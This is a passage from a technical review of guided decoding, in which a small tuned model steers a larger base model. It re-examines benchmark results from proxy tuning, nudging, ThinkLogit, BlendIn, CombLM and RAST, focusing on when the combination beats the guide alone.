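ThinkLogit may recover only part of the gap because distillation teaches kinds of reasoning step that the untuned model lacks. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for such steps in nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained to reason at length. They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards it when added to the model's internal activations.

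The base model writes the solution, but the trained model determines when each kind of step happens. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the program uses the trained model to identify which kind of step comes next and adds the matching vector to the base model.

Steering the base model with learned vectors recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models when the trained model had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. For distilled models, it recovered 11%. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, steering based on the reinforcement-learning model raised the score from 69.5 to 95.5, compared with 97.2 for the trained model, and changed only 11.5% of tokens. Steering based on the distilled model raised the score from 69.4 to 78.4, compared with 97.6 for the trained model. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made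 the base model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the figure for distilled models may be low because they failed to find good vectors. The trained model in each pair serves as both the guide and the directly tuned model, and the steered base model outscored it in only one of 27 comparisons, by 0.7 points. Even so, the results for reinforcement learning suggest that a large base model can produce many correct steps if something else triggers them at the right time.

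On this account, guides trained by reinforcement learning should transfer their skill more easily. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tried two such guides. One was trained on a single example and guided the untuned Qwen2.5-32B. The other, DeepScaleR, had more training and guided the distilled 32B model.

| Guide | Test | Large model | Guide | Combination | Gain over the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
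| One-example guide | AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 17.5 | +2.9 |
| One-example guide | AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 11.2 | +2.9 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 45.8 | 30.0 | 47.5 | +1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 37.9 | +2.9 |

The large model was stronger in all four cases, and the combination beat it each time, but by only four to seven answers out of 240. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning had raised the small model's score from 16.2 to 30.0, but using the resulting model, DeepScaleR, as a guide raised the large model's score by only 1.7 points. The study doesn't include a 32B model trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much a larger model would have gained from it. The results also don't show whether guides trained with reinforcement learning transfer better than distilled ones, because the guides differ in strength and DeepScaleR steered a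 different large model.

### When the two models make different mistakes

Two models with the same score can make up for each other's failures only if they solve different problems. The data that Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues collected to retrain their guide allow a rough check of this. They used each model to generate five solutions to every problem in the two hardest levels of the MATH training set. The 32B base model was right 43% of the time and the 1.5B guide 65%.

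Pairing each of the base model's solutions with each of the guide's on the same problem gives about 144,000 pairs. Only the guide was right in 30% of them, and only the base model in 8%. That 8% would be about 15% if their errors were unrelated, so the two models tended to fail on the same problems. A judge that always picked a correct solution when the pair had one would be right 73% of the time, 8 points more than the guide alone.

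Mixing the models token by token can solve problems that choosing between their finished solutions would not. On one MATH-500 problem about a cubic polynomial, the guide answered 100 and the base model 55. The combination started to write a Python program, then switched to algebra and, after several corrections, reached the right answer, 15. A single printed case doesn't show how often this happens.

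On the six ThinkLogit benchmarks, the gain over the stronger model was largest where the two models scored about the same. On AIME 2024 and level 5 of MATH-500, they were within 3 points, and the gains were 6.3 and 7.8 points. On AIME 2025, they were 10.5 points apart, and there was almost no gain. Code is an exception, with a gain of 5.8 points even though the models were 12.1 points apart. The earlier byte-level experiment fits the pattern, since its two models were less than 4 points apart on GSM8K and combining them gained more than 20 points.

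Combining two models with similar scores helps only if they fail for different reasons. On the last-letter puzzle, both Gemma 2 models scored below 7% alone, but the large one could do most of the task once it had a procedure to follow, and together they reached 86.0%. Both OLMo models scored zero on that puzzle, and so did their combination.

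## When does the guide score higher alone than in combination?

Adding the large base model can also lower the guide's score. In 9 of the 12 comparisons by Xie and colleagues, where the guides had been trained on the test's own subject, the fully tuned small model scored higher than proxy tuning. With nudging, which used general chat models as guides, the guide alone outscored the combination in only 3 of 33 comparisons with Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, and never by more than 2 points. With Llama 3, the guide alone scored higher in most comparisons.

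### Llama 3 and heavier post-training

Fei and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to nudge the pretrained 70B model on the same eleven tests. The last two columns are computed.

| Test | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the guide | Gain over the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| SVAMP | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 | −7.7 | −7.7 |
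| MultiArith | 57.8 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 82.2 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.6 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 93.2 | +1.6 | −5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| StrategyQA | 63.5 | 65.9 | 57.9 | 75.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Dates | 38.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 74.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sport | 48.4 | 68.7 | 50.4 | 81.6 | −18.3 | −18.3 |
| Coin flip | 48.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 76.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
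| Last letters | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 | +20.7 | +8.0 |

The guide alone scored higher than the combination on eight of the eleven tests. Four of those leads are under 2 points and could be chance, but the leads on GSM8K, SVAMP, StrategyQA and sport are each more than two standard errors. On StrategyQA, the combination scored below both of its models. The combination's one large win, on last letters, is unreliable because the guide, like the tuned 70B model, lost marks for writing in capitals. Compared with the base model, nudging still looks successful, with gains on nine of the eleven tests.

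Fei and colleagues attribute the reversal to Llama 3's post-training, which Meta used to strengthen skills including mathematics, coding and reasoning, as well as to teach the model to follow instructions. The small tuned model would then be better than the large pretrained one at the task itself, not only at laying out an answer. As evidence, they cite Meta's reported scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 8B instruction-tuned model scored 51.9 with no examples in the prompt, while the pretrained 70B model scored 41.4 even with examples.

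The MATH scores are a fair test of the idea, because the examples remove much of the base model's disadvantage in format. But MATH is harder than GSM8K, the set of word problems on which the combination lost. Fei and colleagues don't give the base model's GSM8K score with examples, which would show whether it lacked the skill. The base model's score rose from 39.7 alone to 68.5 when nudged, so it evidently had much more of the skill than it showed alone.

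The size of the guide's lead over an unprompted base model doesn't predict whether the guide alone will outscore the combination. On GSM8K, the combination beat the Gemma 2 guide, which led its base model by 57 points, but scored below the Llama 3 guide, which led by 34. Most of the 57-point lead came from format, since the base model, Gemma-2-27b, scored 74.0 when given five examples, higher than its guide.

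The explanation also doesn't account for the largest loss, which was on the sport questions. These ask whether a statement such as "this player scored that kind of goal" is plausible, which has little to do with mathematics or code. The combination scored 50.4, close to the base model's 48.4 and far below the guide's 68.7. Nudging seems to have barely changed the base model's judgement.

Size still mattered on these tests, since the 70B model, after its own post-training, beat the guide by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 12.9 on sport. Nudging didn't achieve those gains, probably because it doesn't correct the base model's confident mistakes, which also seems to have happened with Gemma 2 on MultiArith. The Llama 3 experiment includes only nudging, so it doesn't show whether proxy tuning would have done better.

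### Proxy tuning on code

Liu and colleagues found a similar result with proxy tuning. Their guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on general code and then on Python. The base models were the general Llama 2 models, and the untuned partner was Llama-2-7B. Unlike the chat training in their other experiments, this tuning continued pretraining on specialist text.

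CodexEval gives the model a description of a Python function to write. DS-1000 contains Python problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Both run the model's code against test cases. The score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled solutions is correct. The last two columns are computed.

| Test | Base size | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the base | Gain over the guide |
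|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | +32.0 | −3.2 |
| CodexEval | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | +8.7 | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | +16.6 | −10.8 |
| DS-1000 | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | +6.7 | −3.0 |

Every combination scored higher than its base model, but only one scored higher than the guide alone. Liu and colleagues explain that the scale contrast here is the difference between two general models, neither of which has had the guide's training in code. They suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised.

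The scale contrast can turn a correct choice by the guide into a wrong one, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the correct argument name is "axis" and the wrong one is "dim". The guide scores them at 5 and 3, the 13B general model at 2 and 4, and the 7B general model at 2 and 1. The scale contrast, which is the 13B score minus the 7B score, is then 0 for "axis" and +3 for "dim". Adding it to the guide's scores gives 5 and 6, so the combination picks "dim". Neither general model is reliable on this library, but the formula still adds the difference between their scores as if it were informative.

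General pretraining teaches some programming. Llama-2-70B alone scored 62.0 on CodexEval, nearly twice the 13B model's score, so the scale contrast at 70B must include some coding skill. Consistent with this, moving from 13B to 70B improved the combination by 5 points on CodexEval and nearly 8 on DS-1000, but the combination still did not clearly outscore the guide alone.

The directly tuned 70B model beat the guide by 20.3 points on CodexEval, so a larger model helps a lot once it is trained directly on code. Proxy tuning misses this gain because it takes the effect of training from the small model. If the 70B model learned things from the code that the 7B model couldn't, they would be missing from both the guide and the difference between the two general models.

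On DS-1000, directly tuning the 13B model beat the guide by only 3.3 points, so the combination had little to gain from the larger model. It scored 10.8 points lower than the guide alone.

A guide with specialist training can still gain from being combined with a larger model. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on 7,500 GSM problems, and combining it with the 70B base model raised its score by 13.3 points. Its training was much narrower than CodeLlama's, so the larger model's general pretraining may have had more to add. Combining models can also help on coding tasks. In the ThinkLogit experiments by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, the combination beat its guide by 17.9 points on LiveCodeBench, where the large model was already better than the guide.

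### When the guide intervenes too often

Gan and colleagues developed BlendIn, a replacement for nudging, from a study of when steering fails. They tested nine models on six benchmarks and found that nudging tended to do worse the more often the guide intervened, which they call the intervention paradox. Their explanation is that a bad suggestion leaves the base model in text it would not have written, which makes it less certain about what comes next. That uncertainty triggers more interventions, which compound the problem.

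The clearest comparison pairs two guides with the same base model, Gemma-2-9b. On the full GSM8K test, Qwen3-1.7B intervened at 23.5% of tokens when nudging the base model, and the combination scored 50%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct intervened at 10.0%, and the combination scored 59%. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen guide intervened at 30.9% of tokens and the combination scored 44%, while the Llama guide intervened at 16.6% and the combination scored 48%.

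Where the base model's top token has a probability below 0.4, the default threshold, BlendIn gives each token the probability

α × guide + (1 − α) × base

where α by default depends on the two models' confidence. Suppose the guide gives "wait" 50% and "so" 45%, while the base model gives "wait" 5% and "so" 35%. Nudging would insert "wait". With α at 0.5, "so" wins by 40% to 27.5%, because both models find it reasonable. The rule reduces the influence of an unsure guide, but it has no way to detect a guide that is confidently wrong.

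The table shows three of Gan and colleagues' cross-family pairs, tested on 100 questions from each benchmark. The Llama base model is Llama-3.1-8B, and the Gemma guide is Gemma-3-1b-it.

| Test | Guide and base | Base model | Guide | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen and Llama | 11 | 53 | 27 | 31 |
| GSM8K | Qwen and Gemma | 32 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| GSM8K | Gemma and Llama | 11 | 45 | 59 | 60 |
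| TruthfulQA | Qwen and Llama | 58 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen and Gemma | 40 | 48 | 40 | 42 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma and Llama | 58 | 46 | 45 | 50 |

Only the reversal in the first row is too large to attribute to a sample of 100. Qwen solved 53% of the problems alone, but Qwen and Llama together solved only 27% with nudging and 31% with BlendIn. Gan and colleagues treat Qwen's guidance as unreliable, yet Qwen solved more problems alone than the Gemma guide, which raised the same Llama model to 59%. The problem must lie in how Qwen and Llama work together, which a guide's solo score doesn't measure.

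On TruthfulQA, neither nudging nor BlendIn beat the stronger model in any of these pairs. The same was true of a fourth pair, with a Llama guide and a Gemma base model, where the guide scored 50% alone, nudging scored 47% and BlendIn scored 49%.

Limiting the number of interventions didn't help. When Gan and colleagues rejected all further guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%, GSM8K scores fell for all four cross-family pairs, including a drop from 67% to 58% for the Llama guide with Gemma. Frequent intervention looks more like a result of a bad match than the cause of the poor scores. The researchers also checked whether pairs did worse when the two models shared fewer of their most likely tokens, and found no significant correlation on any of the six benchmarks. With only nine pairs, the check could have detected only a strong correlation.

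*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) makes a related argument about methods that steer with a reward signal. It claims that intervening at every token puts the reward in conflict with the model's own distribution and degrades the text, so its method intervenes only where the model is uncertain. Nudging already has such a rule, but the Qwen and Llama pair shows that the rule isn't sufficient.

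The improvement from blending largely disappears on the full test sets. On GSM8K, BlendIn and nudging score the same to the nearest point in all three pairs tested. On TruthfulQA, BlendIn gains one point in one pair and nothing in the other two. The paper's results for BlendIn are also inconsistent. For Qwen and Llama on the full test sets, the main results give 29% on GSM8K and 47% on TruthfulQA, while a sensitivity test with the same default settings gives 12% and 30%.

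The XSTest results are even harder to interpret. Gemma nudged with the Llama guide scored 10% on 100 prompts but 90% on the full set. The reported margin of error implies that the full set has about 250 prompts, which matches the number of safe prompts in XSTest. A 90% score on that set means about 25 failures, but the 100-prompt test had 90, so the two tests must have used different prompts or different scoring.

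If the small-sample score were a failure rate, it would be consistent with the full-set score for this pair, but not for Qwen with Llama, which scored 3% on the sample and 52% on the full set. On the sample, the Llama and Gemma guides also scored 94% and 96% alone, while the large tuned models scored only 15% and 14%. Taken literally, these would be the largest reversals in the paper, but they are too doubtful to count.

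### Learning how much to trust each model

A combination is less likely to fall below its guide if it can learn to ignore the large model. Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023), in *CombLM*, tuned OPT-1.3B on text from a particular domain and mixed its probabilities with those of the general OPT-30B. They compared a plain average with several kinds of weighting learned from 1,000 passages of the same kind of text, held back from the guide's training. The simplest has a single weight λ:

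λ × guide + (1 − λ) × base

When the guide's weight λ is 1, the combination is just the guide. The fitting procedure can raise λ to 1 if the large model only makes predictions worse on the held-out text. Other versions learn a separate weight for each token in the vocabulary, or use a small neural network to set the weight at every step. One of these uses only the entropy of each model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty.

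The scores are perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts existing text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing evenly among five tokens at each step.

| System | Amazon reviews | Enron emails | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 17.00 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| Base model | 20.37 | 5.53 | 6.50 |
| Plain average | 15.88 | 3.47 | 4.92 |
| One learned weight | 15.80 | 3.27 | 4.84 |
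| One weight per token in the vocabulary | 15.62 | 3.31 | 4.82 |
| Weight set from entropy | 15.50 | 3.24 | 4.78 |

On the Enron emails, the plain average scored worse than the guide alone, but the version with a single learned weight scored better than the guide. The gain was only about 1%, or 2% with the entropy version. Learning more weights didn't always help, as the version with one for each token in the vocabulary scored slightly worse than the guide.

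Mixing in a little of the large model can improve the guide's fit to held-back text even when the large model fits worse overall. This happens when the ratio of the large model's probability to the guide's, averaged over the tokens, is more than 1. In one such case, the ratio is 0.5 for nine tokens and 10 for the tenth, which averages 1.45. A small weight on the large model helps here because it gave the tenth token a much higher probability than the guide did.

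Hedging of this kind can lower perplexity even when neither model's top choice changes, so a lower perplexity needn't mean more correct answers. Ormazabal and colleagues also tested translation, which requires generating text. Averaged over four directions between English and either German or Czech, the guide scored 53.4 on an automatic quality measure and the large model 53.6. All the mixtures, including the plain average, scored between 56.4 and 56.8. Learned weights made little difference here, where the two models were about equally good.

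The method also falls back on the large model when the guide is poor. Before the small model was tuned, a plain average had a perplexity of 21.12 on Amazon reviews, worse than the large model's 20.37, while the entropy version matched the large model. As tuning continued, the advantage over the guide shrank from 12% after 3,000 training steps to 9% by the end, because a guide with more training in the domain has less to gain from general knowledge.

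This protection requires fitting the weights on suitable text, but a small amount is enough. Cutting the fitting data from 1,000 passages to 100 raised the entropy version's perplexity on Amazon reviews only from 15.50 to 15.51. The weights are specific to the domain. Every mixture fitted only on Amazon reviews did worse than the large model on a broad collection of text, and adding some of that text to the fitting data closed most of the gap.

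Tuning α can't make BlendIn fall back to the guide alone, because even at α = 1 the base model still generates tokens wherever it is confident. Proxy tuning could fall back to the guide if a learned weight multiplied the scale contrast instead of the tuning difference, since a weight of zero would then leave only the guide.

### Do better small models make reversals more common?

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between nudging with Llama 2 and with Llama 3. Both experiments steer a 70B base model with a guide about a tenth of its size, on the same tests. Leaving out the last-letter puzzle because of the problem with capitals, the averages over the other ten tests are:

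| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.0 | 54.8 |
| Guide | 46.0 | 71.9 |
| Combination | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Directly tuned large model | 59.3 | 80.9 |

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the guide improved by about 26 points and the combination by only 8. The combination scored well above the guide and slightly above the directly tuned model with Llama 2, but below both with Llama 3. We would expect this if more of a model's ability now comes from post-training, which the large base model hasn't had. But these results cover only one method and one model family, and Llama 3 dates from 2024.

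Results with later models are mixed. Xie and colleagues' task-tuned Qwen3-8B scored higher alone on all three tests, while the ThinkLogit guide scored at least slightly higher with its large model on all six benchmarks. The small OLMo 2 guide scored higher in combination on GSM8K and MMLU but not on AlpacaEval 2. In the BlendIn study, adding the same Llama base model raised one recent guide's GSM8K score and lowered another's.

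A recent guide therefore won't necessarily score higher alone than in combination. The ThinkLogit and OLMo 2 guides were strong for their size, but on most of the tests where the combination clearly gained, the large models alone scored close to the guides or higher. The newest guides in these experiments date from 2025, so the results don't cover small models from 2026.

Whether the guide scores higher alone sometimes also depends on how it was trained. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the combination scored lower than the small tuned model in three Qwen3 comparisons, but it scored higher in all three when they used consistent proxy tuning, which uses the large model while training the guide.

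## What changes when a missing guide-only score is put back?

The reversals with Llama 3 and CodeLlama are visible only because the researchers tested the guides alone. When a paper leaves out the guide-only score, a reader can sometimes find it in another row of the same table or in the paper that introduced the guide. Measured against that score, some reported gains shrink to almost nothing, while others stay nearly the same.

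### RAST on the Qwen 2.5 models

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small model's reinforcement learning can carry over to a larger model, using proxy tuning's formula with a weight of 1. The guides came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained pretrained models of several sizes on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The directly tuned large model had the same kind of training as the guide.

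The six tests are GSM8K, MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems), OlympiadBench (675 problems) and Minerva (272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics). The combinations and the trained models answered every problem 32 times, and their scores are averages over those attempts.

Ouyang and colleagues report a "recovery rate", which measures how much of the gap from the base model is closed. Their main table has no guide-only rows, but it includes the scores of two guides. The trained 7B model appears as the ceiling for the 7B base model, and the trained 14B model as the ceiling for the 14B base model. These two models also guide the larger base models, so their scores can fill the missing guide-only rows. The last two columns below come from the printed scores.

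| Guide and base | Test | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Reported recovery | Gain over the guide | Gap closed from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B on 14B | MATH500 | 63.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 94.4% | +1.1 | 58% |
| 7B on 14B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 123.4% | +0.6 | −50% |
| 7B on 14B | AMC | 47.5 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 76.8% | +0.2 | 7% |
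| 7B on 14B | Minerva | 19.1 | 25.9 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 74.0% | +2.9 | 46% |
| 7B on 14B | OlympiadBench | 31.1 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 75.4% | +0.5 | 15% |
| 7B on 14B | GSM8K | 91.4 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 59.4% | +1.4 | 52% |
| 7B on 32B | MATH500 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 81.9% | +2.7 | 54% |
| 7B on 32B | AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 53.9% | +0.8 | 7% |
| 7B on 32B | AMC | 52.5 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 34.5% | +2.5 | 18% |
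| 7B on 32B | Minerva | 21.0 | 25.9 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 87.3% | +6.1 | 79% |
| 7B on 32B | OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 44.9 | 72.9% | +2.2 | 41% |
| 7B on 32B | GSM8K | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 50.0% | +2.5 | 66% |
| 14B on 32B | MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95.3% | +2.5 | 81% |
| 14B on 32B | AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 61.7% | +3.9 | 30% |
| 14B on 32B | AMC | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74.3% | +6.5 | 60% |
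| 14B on 32B | Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 104.8% | +2.0 | 143% |
| 14B on 32B | OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88.1% | +0.6 | 30% |
| 14B on 32B | GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 84.6% | +0.7 | 64% |

The AMC result for the 14B base model changes most. The combination's recovery rate is 76.8%, but the 7B guide alone would have a rate of 75.0%. The combination's AMC score is 0.2 points higher, or two or three answers out of 1,280. On AIME 2024, the combination beat the guide by only 0.6 points, although its reported recovery of 123.4% looks like the best in the table. Recovery measured from the guide's score is negative there because the 7B guide scored higher than the directly tuned 14B model.

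On Minerva, guided decoding still scores higher than the guide alone. With the 7B guide, the 14B base model added 2.9 points to the guide's score, and the 32B base model added 6.1, or 79% of what direct tuning would have added. AMC also shows a substantial gain when the 14B model guides the 32B model, so the near-tie with the smaller pair doesn't hold for every pair on that test.

The combination beat the guide in all 18 comparisons. It also beat the base model in all 18, including on GSM8K with the 7B guide and the 32B base model, where the base model was the stronger of the two. The comparisons share models and problems, so they are not 18 independent pieces of evidence, but chance alone would seldom produce so consistent a result. The gains are mostly small:

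| Guide and base | Average recovery, guide alone | Average recovery, combination | Average gain over the base | Average gain over the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B on 14B | 69.4% | 83.9% | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 7B on 32B | 29.7% | 63.4% | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 14B on 32B | 64.5% | 84.8% | 10.9 | 2.7 |

The guide's 29.7% would be higher without GSM8K, where it trailed the 32B base model.

The base models' scores are also less certain than the guides'. Each base model answered every problem once, always picking the most probable token, so a single AMC problem changes the score by 2.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues measured the 14B base model at 47.5 on AMC, while Zeng and colleagues measured it at 37.5 with the same kind of decoding. If recovery were calculated from the lower score, it would rise from the reported 77% to 88%, but the share of the gap closed from the guide's score would stay at 7%.

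### Two conclusions that depend on the baseline

Replacing the 7B guide with the 14B guide raised the 32B combination's average score by 2.55 points. The 14B guide alone scores 2.65 points more than the 7B guide alone, so the large model added about as much to one guide as to the other. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that stronger guides yield greater gains, and suggest that the difference between a tuned and an untuned model carries a richer reasoning signal in larger models. The stronger guide did produce a higher combined score, but not a larger gain over the guide alone.

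Guided decoding compares even less favourably with the trained 14B model, which averages 53.5 over the six tests by itself. The 32B base model with the 7B guide averages 53.65, but the combination uses 46 billion parameters for each token, counting the untuned partner. Someone who could train a 14B model would get nearly the same average with less than a third as many parameters.

The 7B guide's average recovery was 83.9% on the 14B base model but only 63.4% on the 32B base model, and Ouyang and colleagues also suggest that a large gap in capability may hinder the transfer. Measured in points over the guide, however, the 32B model gained more than twice as much as the 14B model, as also happened with Llama 2. Their view still has some support, because when the gains and the available room are each summed over the six tests, the combination closed 42% of the gap from the guide at 14B and 35%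 at 32B.

In the same discussion, they cite the 7B base model's rise on GSM8K from 87.7 to 91.9 as an example of applying the 7B shift to a 7B base. But the base model and the untuned partner are the same model there, so 91.9 is the guide's own score.

### When the guide is the weaker model

The third guide in the Qwen tests has 1.5 billion parameters, and the RAST table doesn't include its own score. Zeng and colleagues report one, but it is useful here only if the two set-ups agree. This can be checked because both papers tested the trained 7B, 14B and 32B models. They used the same sampling temperature and rules for extracting and matching answers. Zeng and colleagues took one sampled answer per problem, except on AIME, where they also report an average over 32.

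For those three models, the two papers' scores agree within 0.2 points on GSM8K and within 0.4 on the AIME average. The RAST scores are 1 to 2 points lower on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The papers' scores differ by up to 6.6 points on AMC, and those from Zeng and colleagues are 8 to 13 points higher on Minerva. Neither paper explains the Minerva difference. A guide score taken from another paper can therefore be trusted for GSM8K but is close to useless for Minerva.

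By these figures, the 1.5B guide is much weaker than the models it steers. It scored 59.0 on MATH500 and 74.4 on GSM8K, while the untuned 7B model scored 62.9 and 87.7. The base model is therefore the harder baseline to beat on most tests, and leaving out the guide's score makes little difference. On MATH500, the 1.5B guide raised the 7B, 14B and 32B base models by 5.5, 6.5 and 5.1 points, all measured against the stronger model in each pair. Pairing the 14B base model with the 7B guide gave a higher score than pairing it with the 1.5B guide, but the gain over the stronger model was 1.1 points rather than 6.5.

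Ouyang and colleagues attribute the modest results with this guide to a mismatch between their prompt and the one used in its training. The recovery rate they report with it for Minerva on the 32B base model, 84.1%, appears to be a misprint, because the rate calculated from the printed scores is 32.5%.

### The Llama and code tests

In its Llama 3.1 test, RAST uses an 8B model to guide a 70B base model, but its results table gives scores only for the base model and the combination. The third column below adds the guide's own scores, as reported by Zeng and colleagues, who trained it. Its AIME score is their average over 32 attempts.

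| Test | Base model | Guide | Combination | Gain over the base | Gain over the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.1 | 79.2 | 82.2 | +26.1 | +3.0 |
| MATH500 | 26.2 | 23.0 | 33.1 | +6.9 | +6.9 |
| AMC | 12.5 | 15.0 | 16.9 | +4.4 | +1.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| Minerva | 10.3 | 9.6 | 12.6 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.9 | 5.3 | 7.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

On GSM8K, the 8B guide alone accounts for 23.1 points of the large 26.1-point gain over the base model. The largest gain over the stronger of the two models is on MATH500, where neither did well alone. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the gains on these two tests were high because the guide had trained on similar problems. That fits GSM8K, where training raised the guide's score from 39.7 to 79.2. It explains MATH500 less well, since the trained guide still scored below the untuned 70B model.

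The GSM8K score is the most reliable of the borrowed figures because the two papers agree closely on that test for Qwen, so a 3-point gain is probably real. The AMC figure comes from one attempt at 40 problems. Changing one answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, would move the guide's score by 2.5 points, which is more than the gain of 1.9. This test includes no directly tuned 70B model, so nobody can compute how much of the gap was closed from either starting point.

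For code, RAST steers a 14B Qwen 2.5 model with a 7B guide. The guide's scores are in *Code-R1*, a GitHub repository by ganler that describes two versions of the guide, one trained on 2,000 problems and the other on 12,000. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify which they used, so the table includes both.

| Test | Base model | Guide, 2,000 problems | Guide, 12,000 problems | Combination | Gain over the stronger, 2,000 | Gain over the stronger, 12,000 |
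|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 85.4 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| MBPP+ | 69.6 | 70.1 | 74.3 | 76.5 | +6.4 | +2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.3 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 37.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming tasks with extra test cases. The combination beat both versions of the guide on every test, but its lead on HumanEval+ is only one or three problems out of 164. On MBPP+, the gain is either 24 or 8 problems out of 378, depending on the guide. The test settings are less well matched than for mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues always picked the most probable token, while ganler gives no decoding settings with the scores. The repository specifies version 5 of LiveCodeBench, while RAST reports 880 problems without specifying a version.

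The base model's scores may also be wrong. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they are identical to the scores ganler lists for a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The matches could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the wrong row. If the scores are wrong, the reported gain over the base model is unreliable on these two tests, but the gain over the guide still holds as long as the guide was the stronger model.

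### A larger guide for ThinkLogit

In an additional test, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues replaced the 1.5B guide with a larger one, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same teacher, and kept Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. They measured the gain in this test relative to the base model, whereas in their main table they measured it relative to the stronger of the two models.

| System | AIME 2024 | AMC |
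|---|---|---|
| Base model, 32B | 14.6 | 57.2 |
| Guide alone, 1.5B | 16.2 | 51.2 |
| Combination with the 1.5B guide | 22.5 | 62.2 |
| Guide alone, 7B | not reported | not reported |
| Combination with the 7B guide | 35.8 | 69.9 |
| Directly tuned, 32B | 45.8 | 76.9 |

The larger guide raised the gain over the base model from 7.9 to 21.2 points on AIME and from 5.0 to 12.7 on AMC. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the method transfers the guide's specific reasoning abilities and not just a wordy style. The result is consistent with their conclusion, but a stronger guide would also score higher if it answered alone.

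The 7B guide's score is missing, but one can calculate what it would have to be for each possible outcome. On AIME, the 1.5B combination beat its guide by 6.3 points. The 7B combination beat its own guide by more than that only if the guide scored below 29.5 alone, and it gained nothing if the guide scored 35.8 or more. On AMC, the thresholds are 58.9 and 69.9. All four thresholds lie between the scores of the 1.5B and 32B models from the same distillation, so the 7B combination could plausibly have gained more over its guide than the 1.5B combination did, gained less, or scored below its guide.

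This gap is harder to fill from other sources than the gap in the Llama test, because a score measured with a token limit higher than ThinkLogit's 8,192 would not be comparable. Running the guide under the same limit would mean generating 240 answers for AIME and 320 for AMC.

### How often do papers report the guide alone?

Two further papers on guided decoding leave out the guide's score, with different consequences. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to adjust each token's probability by proxy tuning's formula. It also uses a separately trained scorer to rank 30-token passages. On AlpacaEval 2, the combination raised Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 25.58% to 33.75%.

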